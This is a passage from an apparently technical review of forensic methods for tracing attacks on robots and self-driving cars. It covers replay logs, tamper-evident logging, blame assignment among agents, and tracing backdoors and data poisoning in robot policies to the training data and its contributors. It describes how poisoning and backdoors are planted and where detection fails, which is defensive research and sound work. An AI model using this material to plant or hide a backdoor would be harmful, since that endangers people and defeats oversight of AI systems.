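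Because the attack came days before the crash, the log has to cover those days. The drone's built-in logging used 4.04 GB a day, which would fill a 32 GB card in about eight days. RVPlayer used 0.17 GB a day, which would fill the same card in about six months. It saves every change to a setting and, twice a second, a basic record of position and sensor readings. It records disturbances at a high rate only when the vehicle departs from the model's prediction, because the simulator can compute the rest. Across the tests, RVPlayer's logs took 6.57% of the space of a simple logging design.

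If a sensor received a false signal, the log itself is wrong, so the reconstruction needs a different procedure. Suppose the recorded satellite positions keep the drone on its route, but the wreck lies 200 metres away. A replay based on those positions can't end at the wreck. RVPlayer therefore starts from the crash site, which anyone can measure, finds the sensors whose readings agree with it, and uses those to check the others.

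Choi and colleagues tested RVPlayer on four real and two simulated vehicles, including drones and ground rovers, and on five recordings of real self-driving cars. The 1,194 attack instances covered:

- gradual and split-second false sensor signals
- false signals aimed at the way a car combines its sensors
- tampering with settings
- badly chosen thresholds in safety checks, which an attacker can exploit through physical conditions

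In the reported experiments, RVPlayer found the cause and start time of every attack without wrongly identifying anything else as a cause. Methods adapted from anomaly detection explained only 32 of 53 attacks that used split-second signals or targeted sensor fusion.

The perfect score depends on some favourable assumptions, including that the attacker could not alter the log directly and did not try to evade RVPlayer. The team checked the altered replays of the drone crash against other simulations because the same gust could not be reproduced in a real flight. All the faults were in settings, ordinary code or sensor signals, and none were in a learned component.

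An earlier tool, MAYDAY, looks for bugs in a drone's control program. According to Choi and colleagues, it records the internal states of the drone's controllers during flight, then traces the links between controllers back to the one that went wrong first. A person then inspects the corresponding code. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *From Control Model to Program*, found that four recently patched bugs were still exploitable and alerted the developers. In the parcel-drone case, however, every controller looked abnormal within 0.1 seconds of the turn, and MAYDAY pointed to the position controller instead of the velocity controller, whose gain the attacker had changed. MAYDAY does not replay flights, so it could not test the gain.

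### A red truck and a braking threshold

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to driving software, which has to respond to other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, whereas a drone mostly has to cope with wind. It records the positions of the car and the objects around it, then rebuilds the scene in a simulator. It removes or changes objects until the accident stops happening, then restores the original scene and does the same with the software's settings.

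One example is a car that stopped for no good reason in a roundabout. A neural network in the car's software uses camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead looked a little like a red traffic light, and the estimate rose to about 0.2. The car drove on when the truck was removed, and also when the truck was put back and the threshold was raised to 0.5. It still stopped when the speed limit was raised.

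ROCAS therefore reports the truck as the trigger and the threshold as the misconfiguration. But the accident also required the network's mistake about the truck, and ROCAS doesn't look for the cause of that mistake. A threshold of 0.5 might also make the car less likely to stop for a real red light. Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 accidents of 12 types and report that it identified the responsible setting in each. This is good evidence that ROCAS can find faulty settings, but an investigator who suspected poisoning would need to know why the network reacted to red trucks, as in the Tempe case.

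The search is also slow, since one popular driving system has more than 1,100 settings. ROCAS narrows it by comparing the messages between software modules in the accident run with those in the run without the trigger, then starting from the earliest module whose messages differ.

### What an exact replay needs

ROCAS redraws the scene from recorded positions and outlines, so a sticker on the truck would be missing from the replay unless somebody added it. Investigators therefore need the images that the network received. They can then rerun the network on those images and compare its outputs with the recorded ones, without a simulator. This only works one step at a time, because a different action would have changed what the camera saw next.

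Investigators also need the exact version of the model, since an update can remove the behaviour they are looking for. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so investigators need the random seed too, which is the number that fixes a program's random choices. Suppose a policy opens its gripper on 10% of attempts with a given image. If an investigator replayed the image ten times with different seeds, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the gripper never opened, and the investigator might wrongly clear the policy.

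Even with all three, the arithmetic can give different results. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gets 0.6000000000000001, but if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, it gets 0.6. A server that handles several requests together may add the numbers in a different order each time, so Du and Chen run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. If a company rents a model that it can't control this closely, Du and Chen accept repeated runs and a confidence interval instead.

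Sakib, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out that messages between programs inside a robot can arrive late or get lost, so playing back a log may not reproduce the fault. They propose recording each message at the program that receives it.

### Ranking causes without a replay

Many investigators have no simulator that can rebuild the event. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studies failures of Volvo's driverless haul trucks, for which engineers often have only a short fault report and one recording of several gigabytes. Ordinary programs first reduce the recording to a timeline. Several language-model agents then look for causes separately, using different methods, and causes found by more than one agent rank higher.

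The team tested this on 12 incidents that engineers had already solved. In 10 of them, one of the three top-ranked explanations named a file that the engineers had changed in their repair. A single agent with the same model and tools did so in 8. The median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

Naming the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers who knew the repairs judged whether any of the three explanations identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in 9 cases and the other in 4. In three cases, the system named a correct file or module but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations.

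The person who files the report can also mislead the analysis. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. A brief excess of speed had switched off the search for ground the truck couldn't drive on, but the reporter blamed the speed control. The single agent followed the reporter's theory and missed the defect. The larger system gives such theories to only one agent, and another of its agents found the defect, though the defect ranked third. A report that says "probably hacked" could mislead an investigation in the same way.

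All 12 incidents ended in a repair to ordinary software, so the study provides no evidence about attacks or learned components. Crafted inputs might be particularly hard for this method because the timeline favours readings that look abnormal, and a camera that correctly records a misleading sign produces no abnormal reading.

### Protecting the log from the people who keep it

These methods all assume that the log is genuine, but a car's owner, its maker or an investigator might gain from changing it. In AVGuard, a logging system for self-driving cars by Hoque and Hasan, in *AVGuard*, the car computes a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

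$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1}).$$

If somebody later edits entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The car publishes the hashes on the web at the end of each day, so anyone can compare them with the log. It also encrypts each entry so that only the law enforcement agency can read it, and the maker signs the result.

Hoque and Hasan tested the scheme on 12,000 frames of Waymo driving data. It added 32 bytes per entry, or 384 KB in total. They also tried a Bloom filter, a compact summary used to check whether an entry belongs to a set. The filter took up about 21 KB but was slower, and it has a 0.1% chance of accepting an entry that doesn't belong.

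The published hashes protect entries only after publication. Hoque and Hasan assume that the car collects and publishes its logs honestly. A maker that could change entries before the day's publication could probably sign a false log with a consistent chain.

The scheme also can't protect data the car never logged. A self-driving car produces about 4,000 GB of data a day, so AVGuard stores summaries, such as the number of cars, pedestrians and road signs in a frame. If a sticker hid a stop sign from the car, the log would accurately record that the car detected no sign, but it wouldn't contain the image that could show why.

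### Dividing responsibility among several agents

When several programs, robots and people give each other orders, investigators must also work out whose message led to the harm. In Du and Chen's system, Audita, every message carries its sender's signature and lists the earlier messages it is based on. Audita then assigns causes in three steps.

It first discards messages that never took effect. For the rest, it looks for the smallest set whose removal would have prevented the harm, and gives each message in that set a degree of responsibility:

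$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}.$$

$X$ is the set of messages to remove, and $W$ is the set of any other messages that the analysis must keep as they were. Audita replays the event without the messages in $X$ and reports them as a cause only if the risk of harm falls.

Suppose a route planner and a remote operator each order the delivery robot to open its gripper, and either order would have been enough. The gripper still opens if only one order is removed, so a test that removes one message at a time would clear both senders. Audita removes both, so $X$ has two messages, $W$ is empty, and each sender's responsibility is 1/2. If a third order was lost in transit, its sender's responsibility is zero. A missing message, such as a halt that a supervisor should have sent, can also count as a cause. Audita finds a sender culpable only if the sender also broke a duty that the operator had registered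 in advance.

Du and Chen tested Audita on language-model agents that solved school maths problems together, with faults added on purpose. They measured error as the sum of the gaps between each agent's reported and correct responsibility.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which share out blame by average contribution | 0.223 |
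| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita had zero error on simulated robot accidents, but this mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the benchmark defines correct responsibility the same way Audita does. A more informative test used 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita blamed no one, while the language models always blamed somebody, even when the question offered "none" as an answer. Forged messages didn't change Audita's verdict, but on an unsigned copy of the log, they shifted blame to an innocent party in all 450 attempts.

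Audita's advantage depends on replay. On 184 outside logs that couldn't be replayed, it identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models. Du and Chen acknowledge that it also can't detect influence that never passed through the recorded messages. A misleading roadside sign is one example. If the robot's policy is poisoned, it will sign the harmful order with a valid key, so Audita could trace the drop to the policy but not to whoever poisoned it.

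### Working out the method from the input

Investigators who have the altered input may be able to tell which attack produced it, because each method may leave a characteristic pattern. Some methods, unlike the fast gradient sign method, change certain pixel values far more than others.

Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, trained a network to recognise such patterns. They attacked three image classifiers with the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner. The last two methods search for very small changes that still fool the classifier. The small images came from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The network had to pick the right answer from three candidates, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

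| What the network had to identify | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attack method, with changes limited by their total size | 70–78% | 66–78% |
| Attack method, with two of the three limited by the largest change to any pixel | 50–58% | 99–100% |
| The classifier that the attacker used to compute the change | 50–83% | 84–100% |
| The attack's settings | 28–70% | 32–100% |

The ranges cover different classifiers and, in the last two rows, different attacks. The network usually identified the attack method more accurately than guessing would, but for some attacks it could not identify the settings at all. Accuracy also varied widely between attacks. In one CIFAR-10 test with an overall accuracy of 70%, the network recognised 97% of the fast gradient sign images but only 30% of the Carlini & Wagner images.

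Dotter and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network was only measuring how large the changes were. They also assumed that somebody had already identified each image as attacked. The network had no "unknown" option, so it would attribute a clean image, or one made with a fourth method, to one of the three.

In *Forensics for Adversarial Machine Learning through Attack Mapping Identification*, Yan, Kim and Raich tried to identify which of 12 candidate attacks had been used on a set of MNIST images. Their program tries to recover the original images from the attacked ones, and uses the result to choose the attack that fits best. They report that it was effective at finding the right attack, which random guessing would do about 8% of the time.

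Neither experiment used a robot or a printed patch, so these results apply most directly to attackers who change the numbers inside the machine.

Dotter and colleagues hope that knowing the method used in an attack will eventually help to identify the group behind it, but they generated all of their attacks with a modified version of a free software library. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, one of whom always uses a certain method, and half of the others would have chosen it too. Even if the investigator identifies the method with certainty, the probability that this suspect is responsible rises only from 1% to about 2%.

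### The dropped parcels, with two kinds of log

How well investigators can reconstruct why the delivery robot drops parcels near a certain sign depends largely on which record survived. In both cases below, the supplier still has the right version of the policy.

If only compressed video is available, the supplier decodes it, guesses the instruction and joint readings, and runs the policy on the frames before the drop. Suppose the policy commands the gripper to open in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 1 of 20 when a grey box covers the sign. The box itself could affect the policy, so the supplier also tries a box of the same size over the wall instead, and the policy commands the gripper to open in 17 of 20 runs. The sign therefore affects the command, at least for this policy under the guessed conditions.

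If the policy never opens the gripper, the supplier learns very little, because the guessed instruction may lack a trigger word, the joint readings may be wrong, or compression may have erased a faint pattern.

Here the robot saved the exact tensors (arrays of numbers) that the policy received: the resized image, the encoded instruction and the joint readings. It also saved the random seed and the policy's output. A replay on the same hardware and software should reproduce that output exactly. If it doesn't, the test bench may be running a different policy from the robot's, or somebody may have altered the record.

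If the outputs match, the supplier can change one thing at a time, such as the sign, a word in the instruction or a joint reading. It can also run the previous version of the policy on the same tensors. If that version keeps its grip, the behaviour probably came from the latest round of training. This does not prove an attack, because the policy could have learned the same behaviour innocently in that round.

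| Question | Compressed video only | Exact tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Did the policy order the gripper to open? | Not directly | Yes, if the replay matches |
| Did the sign cause it? | Probably, if the replay also opens the gripper | Yes, for that moment |
| Did a word or a joint reading trigger it? | No answer | Yes or no |
| Did somebody alter the image after the camera took it? | Only if the change was obvious | Yes or no, with an uncompressed copy from the camera |
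| Which known method produced the change? | Probably no answer | Perhaps, if the method is among the candidates |
| Did somebody plant the behaviour on purpose? | No answer | No answer |
| Who did it? | No answer | No answer |

Saving tensors need not take much storage. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, or about 0.6 MB at four bytes each. At ten images a second, 30 seconds would take about 180 MB. The robot could keep only the latest 30 seconds, and save them permanently whenever the gripper opened away from a delivery address.

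## Experiments in tracing failures to training data, and provenance records

An exact replay can show that the delivery robot's policy commanded the gripper to open in response to a sign, but not where the policy learned to do this. If the supplier suspects the training data, it has to find the training records responsible, perhaps forty among several thousand, and then find out who contributed them. Researchers have built programs that search for such records, but have tested the programs mainly on classifiers. Identifying the contributor depends on provenance records kept before the failure.

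### Discarding the innocent records

One way to test a record's influence is to remove it, retrain the policy and check whether the gripper still opens. If forty demonstrations taught the behaviour, the gripper will probably still open after any one of them is removed, because the other 39 remain. Testing every group of forty is impossible, because a set of 5,000 demonstrations contains about 10¹⁰⁰ such groups.

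Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, instead discard the records that a failure did not need until only the responsible ones remain. Their program starts with one input that a classifier got wrong, the classifier itself and the whole training set. It then repeats three steps:

1. It calculates how each remaining record affects the model's weights, and groups records with similar effects.
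2. It adjusts the weights to cancel the effect of one group, a shortcut called unlearning that avoids retraining.
3. It runs the failed input through the adjusted model. If the answer hasn't changed, the program discards the group as innocent.

The program stops when it can't discard any more. Grouping matters because poisoned records tend to affect the weights in similar ways, so they end up together.

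The precision of such a program is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and its recall is the share of poisoned records that it flags. Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on image and malware classifiers, and three of the attacks left the training labels unchanged. Precision was over 98.4% and recall over 96.8% across all six. The team also turned four existing defences into traceback tools, and all four failed on the stronger attacks.

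These results assume that the investigator has the model, all the training data and the exact input that caused the failure. They also assume that the attacker poisoned at most half the data and changed nothing else, so they don't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly and leaves no poisoned record. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) found that the unlearning shortcut differs significantly from real retraining, and that an attacker can exploit the difference.

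Nobody has tested the program on a robot, but a gripper that opens or stays closed resembles a classifier with two answers. The supplier could therefore start tracing from the frame at which the policy issued the command. If a robot gradually drifts off course, there is no single wrong output to start from.

### Scoring each record's influence

Other methods give every record a score. A record's influence is the change in an output that would have resulted from leaving that record out of training. Calculating this exactly requires one retraining per record, so researchers estimate it with an influence function:

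$$I(z_i, \hat z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(\hat z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is one of $n$ training records, $\hat z$ is the failed input paired with the model's wrong answer, and $L$ is the error that training reduces. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how the error on one item changes with each weight. The matrix $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. If the gradients for $z_i$ and $\hat z$ point in similar directions, learning the record also pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

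The formula assumes a simpler error surface than a neural network has. When Shan and colleagues used it to trace a backdoor in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, precision and recall were below 69%. On a larger image collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect, since each poisoned record contributes only a little.

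Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found another reason why influence scores can miss poisoned records. A model makes almost no error on a record it has learned well, so the record's gradient is tiny and its score is low. When a backdoor succeeds, the model has learned the poisoned records well, so they can get low scores too.

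Their remedy, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), compares the directions of the gradients and ignores their lengths. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for the failed input is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Training record | Gradient | Product with (3, 4) | Product divided by both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent but unusual | (10, 0) | 30 | 0.6 |
| Poisoned and well learned | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 1.0 |

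The ordinary product ranks the clean record far above the poisoned one, but after the division the poisoned record ranks first. GAS sums such scores over several points in training, so the supplier must have saved the weights at those points.

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem on a classifier trained on 10,000 photographs to tell frogs from aeroplanes, with 150 handwritten zeros added and labelled as aeroplanes. When the classifier sees a new handwritten zero, those 150 images should influence its answer most, but existing estimators consistently failed to rank them highly. Ignoring gradient length improved the ranking up to 25-fold on a measure that combines precision and recall. In tests on images, text and speech, GAS found up to 100% of the planted records without flagging any clean ones.

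Influence scores may also help tell an attack from an ordinary error. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that an ordinary output usually depends on many weak influences, while the target of an attack has unusually many strong ones. The supplier could compare the frames from the dropped parcels with frames from ordinary deliveries. If forty demonstrations strongly influenced only the drops, the policy probably learned the behaviour from them. That would not establish an attack, because the demonstrators could have behaved that way without meaning harm, and Shinohara and colleagues proved that data alone can't always distinguish the two.

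Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that both Shan and colleagues' program and GAS did worse when some labels were much more common than others in the training data. Such imbalance is normal in robot data, where the gripper stays closed for most of a delivery.

### When many parties train one model

Delivery companies may not want to share footage of their customers' doorsteps. In federated learning, each participant keeps its recordings and trains a copy of the model on them. It sends only the resulting change in the weights to a server, which averages the changes, updates the shared model and starts another round. The server never receives the recordings, so traceback can only identify a participant.

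Jia and colleagues' method, FLForensics, scores participant $i$ by

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}.$$

In round $t$, $w_t$ is the shared model, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the change that participant $i$ sent, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives the wrong answer $y$ to the failed input $x$. A high score therefore means the participant's changes made the wrong answer more likely.

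An honest participant can also score highly if its robots mostly record the moment of handover, because its data will push the shared model towards opening the gripper in general. FLForensics therefore calculates another score, $s'_i$, for an ordinary input with the same answer, such as a frame at a delivery address. Honest participants of this kind score highly on both inputs, while malicious ones score highly only on the failed input.

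Suppose 20 malicious participants each score 8 on the failed input and 1 on the ordinary one, while 10 honest participants with many handovers each score 6 and 9. The method excludes the other participants because they score below zero on the failed input. The threshold is the total score on the ordinary input divided by the total on the failed input, (20 + 90) / (160 + 60) = 0.5. The malicious group's ratio of 1/8 is below the threshold, and the honest group's ratio of 9/6 is above it.

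However, the threshold is an average over the groups under suspicion, so at least one of them always falls at or below it. Even if something other than an attack caused the drops, the rule would flag somebody as long as any group had a positive score. Investigators therefore need to establish that an attack took place before they use the rule. Jia and colleagues describe a way to adapt FLForensics to establish this.

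They tested it with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious by default, on four image datasets and one text dataset. They report that it accurately identified the malicious participants, including those who adapted their attacks to avoid it, while defences applied during training failed in most scenarios. They also prove that the scores separate honest participants from malicious ones, under assumptions that they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

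The server needs to have saved the shared model and every participant's changes from selected rounds. For a policy with 450 million weights at four bytes each, one copy takes 1.8 GB, so ten saved rounds with 100 participants would take about 1.8 TB. A company can afford that much storage, but someone has to decide to save the data before training starts.

UTrace, a system by Rose and colleagues, works in a stricter privacy setting, where several servers train the model together and none of them can read the data. It gives each data owner one score, because scores for individual records might reveal what the records contain. Averaging over all of an owner's records would hide a small attack. If 40 of an owner's 10,000 records score 0.9 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.0036. UTrace therefore scores each owner using only their most relevant records.

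The earlier system Camel cancels one owner's contribution and checks whether the failure disappears. According to Rose and colleagues, this works well against a single malicious owner but less well when several share the poisoned records. If two owners each hold twenty of the forty demonstrations, removing either owner may leave enough poisoned demonstrations to make the gripper open. Gradient-based scores don't depend on removing anyone, and Rose and colleagues report that UTrace handled both shared poisoning and small amounts of poisoned data in tests of ten attacks on four datasets.

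Data owners may have left by the time something fails, or privacy law may have required them to delete their data. UTrace therefore saves gradients during training, but only for the model's last layer and in compressed form. These gradients can be used to identify an owner without the original records, but an investigator would need the records themselves to check whether they showed a sign and an opening gripper.

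### Which demonstrations made a robot fail

Robot researchers already use influence estimates to choose training data, because poor demonstrations can make a policy worse. They have to connect the demonstrations to the result of a whole rollout rather than to single actions.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, run the policy several times and mark each rollout $\tau$ with $R(\tau) = 1$ for success or −1 for failure. They estimate how much each demonstration $\xi$ encouraged the actions the robot took, and add up the results:

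$$\Psi(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau} \frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of rollouts, $T$ is their length, and $\Psi_a$ estimates how much learning action $a$ in situation $s$ raised the probability of action $a'$ in situation $s'$. If a demonstration's total effect is 4 on a failed rollout and 1 on a successful one, its score is (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5, and the demonstration becomes a candidate for removal.

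Agia and colleagues matched the best published policies on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark, using less than a third of the data chosen in this way. They also report that the method can identify data that taught a robot to rely on a misleading cue, which is close to what happened to the delivery robot. But the scores reflect only the rollouts that the investigator collects. If the sign appears in none of them, the forty demonstrations may look harmless or even useful.

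*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) predicts how well a policy would perform after training on any given selection of the data. One version trains many policies on random selections and uses the results to fit a score for each record. The method can judge a policy by its error on a few set-aside demonstrations of the task, which avoids running robots. It beat earlier selection methods by 10% across 50 simulated tasks. But a backdoored policy will do well on clean demonstrations, so an investigator would need to include correct demonstrations recorded near the sign.

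Dass and colleagues also found that scores for single training examples are often noisy, because each one appears only a few times in training. They therefore score examples in groups, by neighbouring moments, task or source. Grouping by contributor would help an investigator, but it could hide someone who mixed forty poisoned demonstrations with thousands of good ones.

The calculation used to take too much computing time for large VLAs. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients and approximates $H^{-1}$, which cut the computing time for a model with billions of weights from 8,054.6 GPU-hours to 25.7, or from about eleven months on one GPU to about a day. In simulation, a policy trained on the half of the data that ATHENA ranked highest succeeded in 43.36% of ordinary tests, compared with 43.42% for a policy trained on everything.

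On six tasks with real robot arms, training on two thirds of the data, chosen by ranking, gave a success rate of 68%, compared with 60% for the full data and 50% for a random two thirds. With 25 trials per task, chance could explain the gap between 68% and 60%, but is unlikely to explain the one between 68% and 50%. The rankings therefore seem to contain real information about the demonstrations.

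Still, choosing a good half of a dataset is much easier than finding forty particular records in it. In the simulated tests, the top-ranked tenth of the data gave a success rate of 44.70%, slightly higher than the full set. Because leaving out the other nine tenths made so little difference, success rates are weak evidence of whether the method ranked any one demonstration correctly.

### A test on deliberately bad demonstrations

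*IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the only published test in which researchers put bad demonstrations into a controller's training data and then tried to find them. They trained small networks on 100 demonstrations of each of six simulated tasks, and made between 5% and 20% of the demonstrations faulty. Their method averages three influence estimates: one based on broken safety limits, one that gives more weight to early steps, and one that accounts for how the machine amplifies errors.

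They measured how often a randomly chosen bad demonstration ranked above a randomly chosen good one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.5.

| Task | Ordinary influence, 10% faulty | *IF-CPS*, 10% faulty | *IF-CPS*, 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Controlling a pendulum | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
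| Flying a quadrotor in a figure of eight | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Heating and cooling a building | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Running a chemical reactor | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The new method beat ordinary influence functions in 18 of the 24 combinations of task and dose. But each figure is an average of only three runs, and some runs disagreed completely. The quadrotor's 0.67 has a standard deviation of 0.47, which almost certainly means that two runs ranked the demonstrations perfectly and the third ranked every bad one below every good one. An investigator with a single trained policy wouldn't know which kind of run produced it.

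When Li and colleagues removed the 30% of demonstrations with the highest scores, they caught 12 to 20 of the 20 faulty ones, depending on the task. Random removal would catch about six. With 100 demonstrations, the 30 removed would include 10 to 18 good ones, a precision of 40% to 67%. The method would be useful for cleaning a dataset but a poor basis for accusing anyone of corrupting the data.

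The test also leaves out the hardest part of finding a backdoor, which is that a trigger keeps the fault hidden in ordinary tests. Li and colleagues don't mention a trigger or describe how they made the faulty demonstrations. An attacker may also need to poison a much smaller share of the data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* describes a VLA backdoor that needs only five poisoned demonstrations among 500, or 1%. Removing 30% of that dataset would mean discarding 150 demonstrations to catch five.

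*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) defends a poisoned arm by finding suspicious regions of the camera image that are irrelevant to the task and cleaning them before the policy acts. This could keep a delivery robot working, but it doesn't trace the attack to training records, so the supplier would still not know which demonstrations to remove.

### Computed gains and reward logs

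Influence estimates are almost exact for a feedback gain computed from recordings. *Influence Functions for Data Attribution in System Identification and LQR Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with the results of leaving out one recording at a time and redesigning the controller. On linear machines with 2 to 10 states, the correlation was above 0.99, and the estimates were 7 to 60 times faster to compute. *Trajectory Influence Functions for Stochastic LQR* (2026) reports similar agreement when random disturbances affect the machine, including for a hovering quadrotor.

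These estimates would help if an attacker had altered one recording in twenty. They would not expose the attack that Digge and colleagues proved possible, which shifts every record in the same way. Every record then fits the same false model of the machine, so leaving one out leads to the same bad controller, and even perfectly accurate influence scores would be near zero for all of them.

Tracing failures to training data is harder in reinforcement learning because the program's own behaviour affects what data it collects next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) scores the influence of each record from one round of training, where a record contains an observation, an action and a reward. *RL-IF* (2026) argues that such scores capture only part of a record's influence, because a record can change the policy directly and also change what the program later encounters. *RL-IF* estimates both effects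 over several rounds.

Both studies use the scores to filter out unhelpful experience. No published experiment seems to have planted false rewards in a training log and then tried to trace them. A supplier who wanted to try this would need the complete records from each round, which training programs usually overwrite. A malicious buffer like the one Vyas and colleagues built would make even saved records unreliable.

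### Keeping track of the data

A traceback program returns a set of record numbers. To investigate them, the supplier needs a log linking each record to its contributor, upload time and any later changes. Shan and colleagues note that such logs can reveal either the source of the poisoned data or the point at which somebody inserted it.

The simplest provenance record is a list of hashes, one for each demonstration. At 32 bytes each, a million hashes take 32 MB. The supplier can also hash them in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. Changing any demonstration changes this final hash, so publishing it commits the supplier to the dataset's contents without revealing them. To prove later that a demonstration was in the dataset, the supplier needs to show only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

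Computing the hashes also takes little time. At 500 MB per second, one processor core would hash 10 TB in under six hours. Storing older versions of the data takes more resources. Twelve full monthly copies of a 10 TB dataset would take 120 TB, but if only 2% of the records change each month, the original and eleven sets of changes would take about 12 TB. With these older versions, the supplier could compare the March and September datasets and see whether the forty demonstrations were new or somebody had edited existing ones. From the hashes alone, the supplier could tell that a record had changed but not what it used to contain.

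Contributors can also sign their uploads with a secret key. The signature should cover the demonstration's hash and its description, such as the task, robot and date, so that nobody can attach a valid signature to a different file. If the supplier signs a dated receipt in return, neither side can easily deny the upload.

The supplier can sign the finished policy in the same way, along with the final hash of the dataset and the version of the training code. The delivery company can then check that the policy file on its robot is the one the supplier released. This check would catch the 68 bits flipped in the *FlipVLA* attack if they were flipped in the stored file, but not if somebody flipped them in the computer's memory after the check. A poisoned policy that the supplier had trained in good faith would also pass.

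A signed statement that a policy was trained on a certain dataset doesn't prove that it was. For stronger evidence, the supplier can save the weights at regular points in training and publish their hashes, and an outside checker can rerun some of the stretches in between. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches, the supplier secretly used other data in 20 of them, and the checker reruns 50 at random. The checker has about a 64% chance of catching at least one, using 5% of the compute needed for training. If the supplier used other data in only one stretch, the chance is 5%.

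Like a replay, a rerun of the training may not match the original exactly, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a careful cheater might hide changes within that margin. Cryptographic proofs can avoid the rerun and keep the data private, but producing one takes far more computing than the training, so they are probably impractical for large robot policies today. Even a perfect proof would not rule out a backdoor hidden in the choice of random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' bank example.

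### From a flagged record to a contributor

Small errors in traceback can lead to false accusations. Suppose 100 contributors each uploaded 1,000 demonstrations, and one of them supplied the forty poisoned ones. A traceback program that worked as well on demonstrations as Shan and colleagues' did on classifiers would flag about 39 of the forty and, on average, 0.6 innocent ones. If the errors are independent, it would flag at least one innocent demonstration in 47% of such investigations, and a supplier who suspected everyone with a flagged demonstration would suspect an innocent contributor about as often.

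The number of flagged records per contributor is a better guide, since 39 flagged records from one account are more suspicious than one. This fails if the attacker uploaded one poisoned demonstration from each of forty accounts. The supplier would then have to look for links between the accounts, such as shared payment details or uploads from the same computer.

Suppose instead that all forty came from a contractor the supplier had approved, that every file matches its hash from the day of upload, and that every signature is valid. Several explanations are still possible.

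| What may have happened | Would the hash and signature checks pass? | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor poisoned the demonstrations | Yes | Messages, payments, discarded recordings |
| One employee did it without the contractor's knowledge | Yes | Shift records and logins |
| Somebody stole the contractor's key and uploaded the files | Yes | Logins on the computer that held the key |
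| Somebody interfered with the place where the contractor was recording | Yes | Footage of the site |
| The operator innocently set parcels down beside such signs | Yes | The same operator's other demonstrations |
| An intruder changed the files after the upload | No | The supplier's access logs |

The hash and signature checks rule out only the intruder, and only if that person could not also replace the stored hashes and obtain the contractor's key. A hash shows that a file is unchanged, and a signature shows which key signed it. Neither shows who used the key or whether the demonstration was honest.

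The signature does help to limit the damage. The supplier can find every other demonstration signed with the same key, set them aside and retrain without them. It can also ask when the contractor last had sole control of the key. Theft is a more plausible explanation if the contractor reported it before the upload than if they reported it after the accusation.

To check the content, the supplier could ask a different contractor to record the same task and compare the results, which would roughly double the cost of that data. It could also put a signing key inside the recording robot, so that a contributor could not easily invent joint readings or edit the video. But the signature would only prove that the robot made those movements, and a contractor who wanted to teach the policy to drop parcels could steer the robot to the sign and open the gripper.

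## Experiments in finding manipulation inside the model

An investigator who cannot get the training data may still be able to examine the trained policy. The policy's weights store everything it learned, including any backdoor, so testing them could reveal tampering that no upload log recorded. Researchers have tried such tests on sign classifiers, simulated walking figures and robot arms. Most of the tests need an exact copy of the network that misbehaved, which can be difficult to get.

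### Rebuilding a network from memory

The supplier's archived copy may differ from the network on the machine, because some systems keep learning after delivery, each from its own data. Apple's Face ID, for example, retrains on new pictures of the phone's owner. A maker may also encrypt the stored file or load it from a server abroad. But while a network is running, its weights have to be in the machine's memory in usable form.

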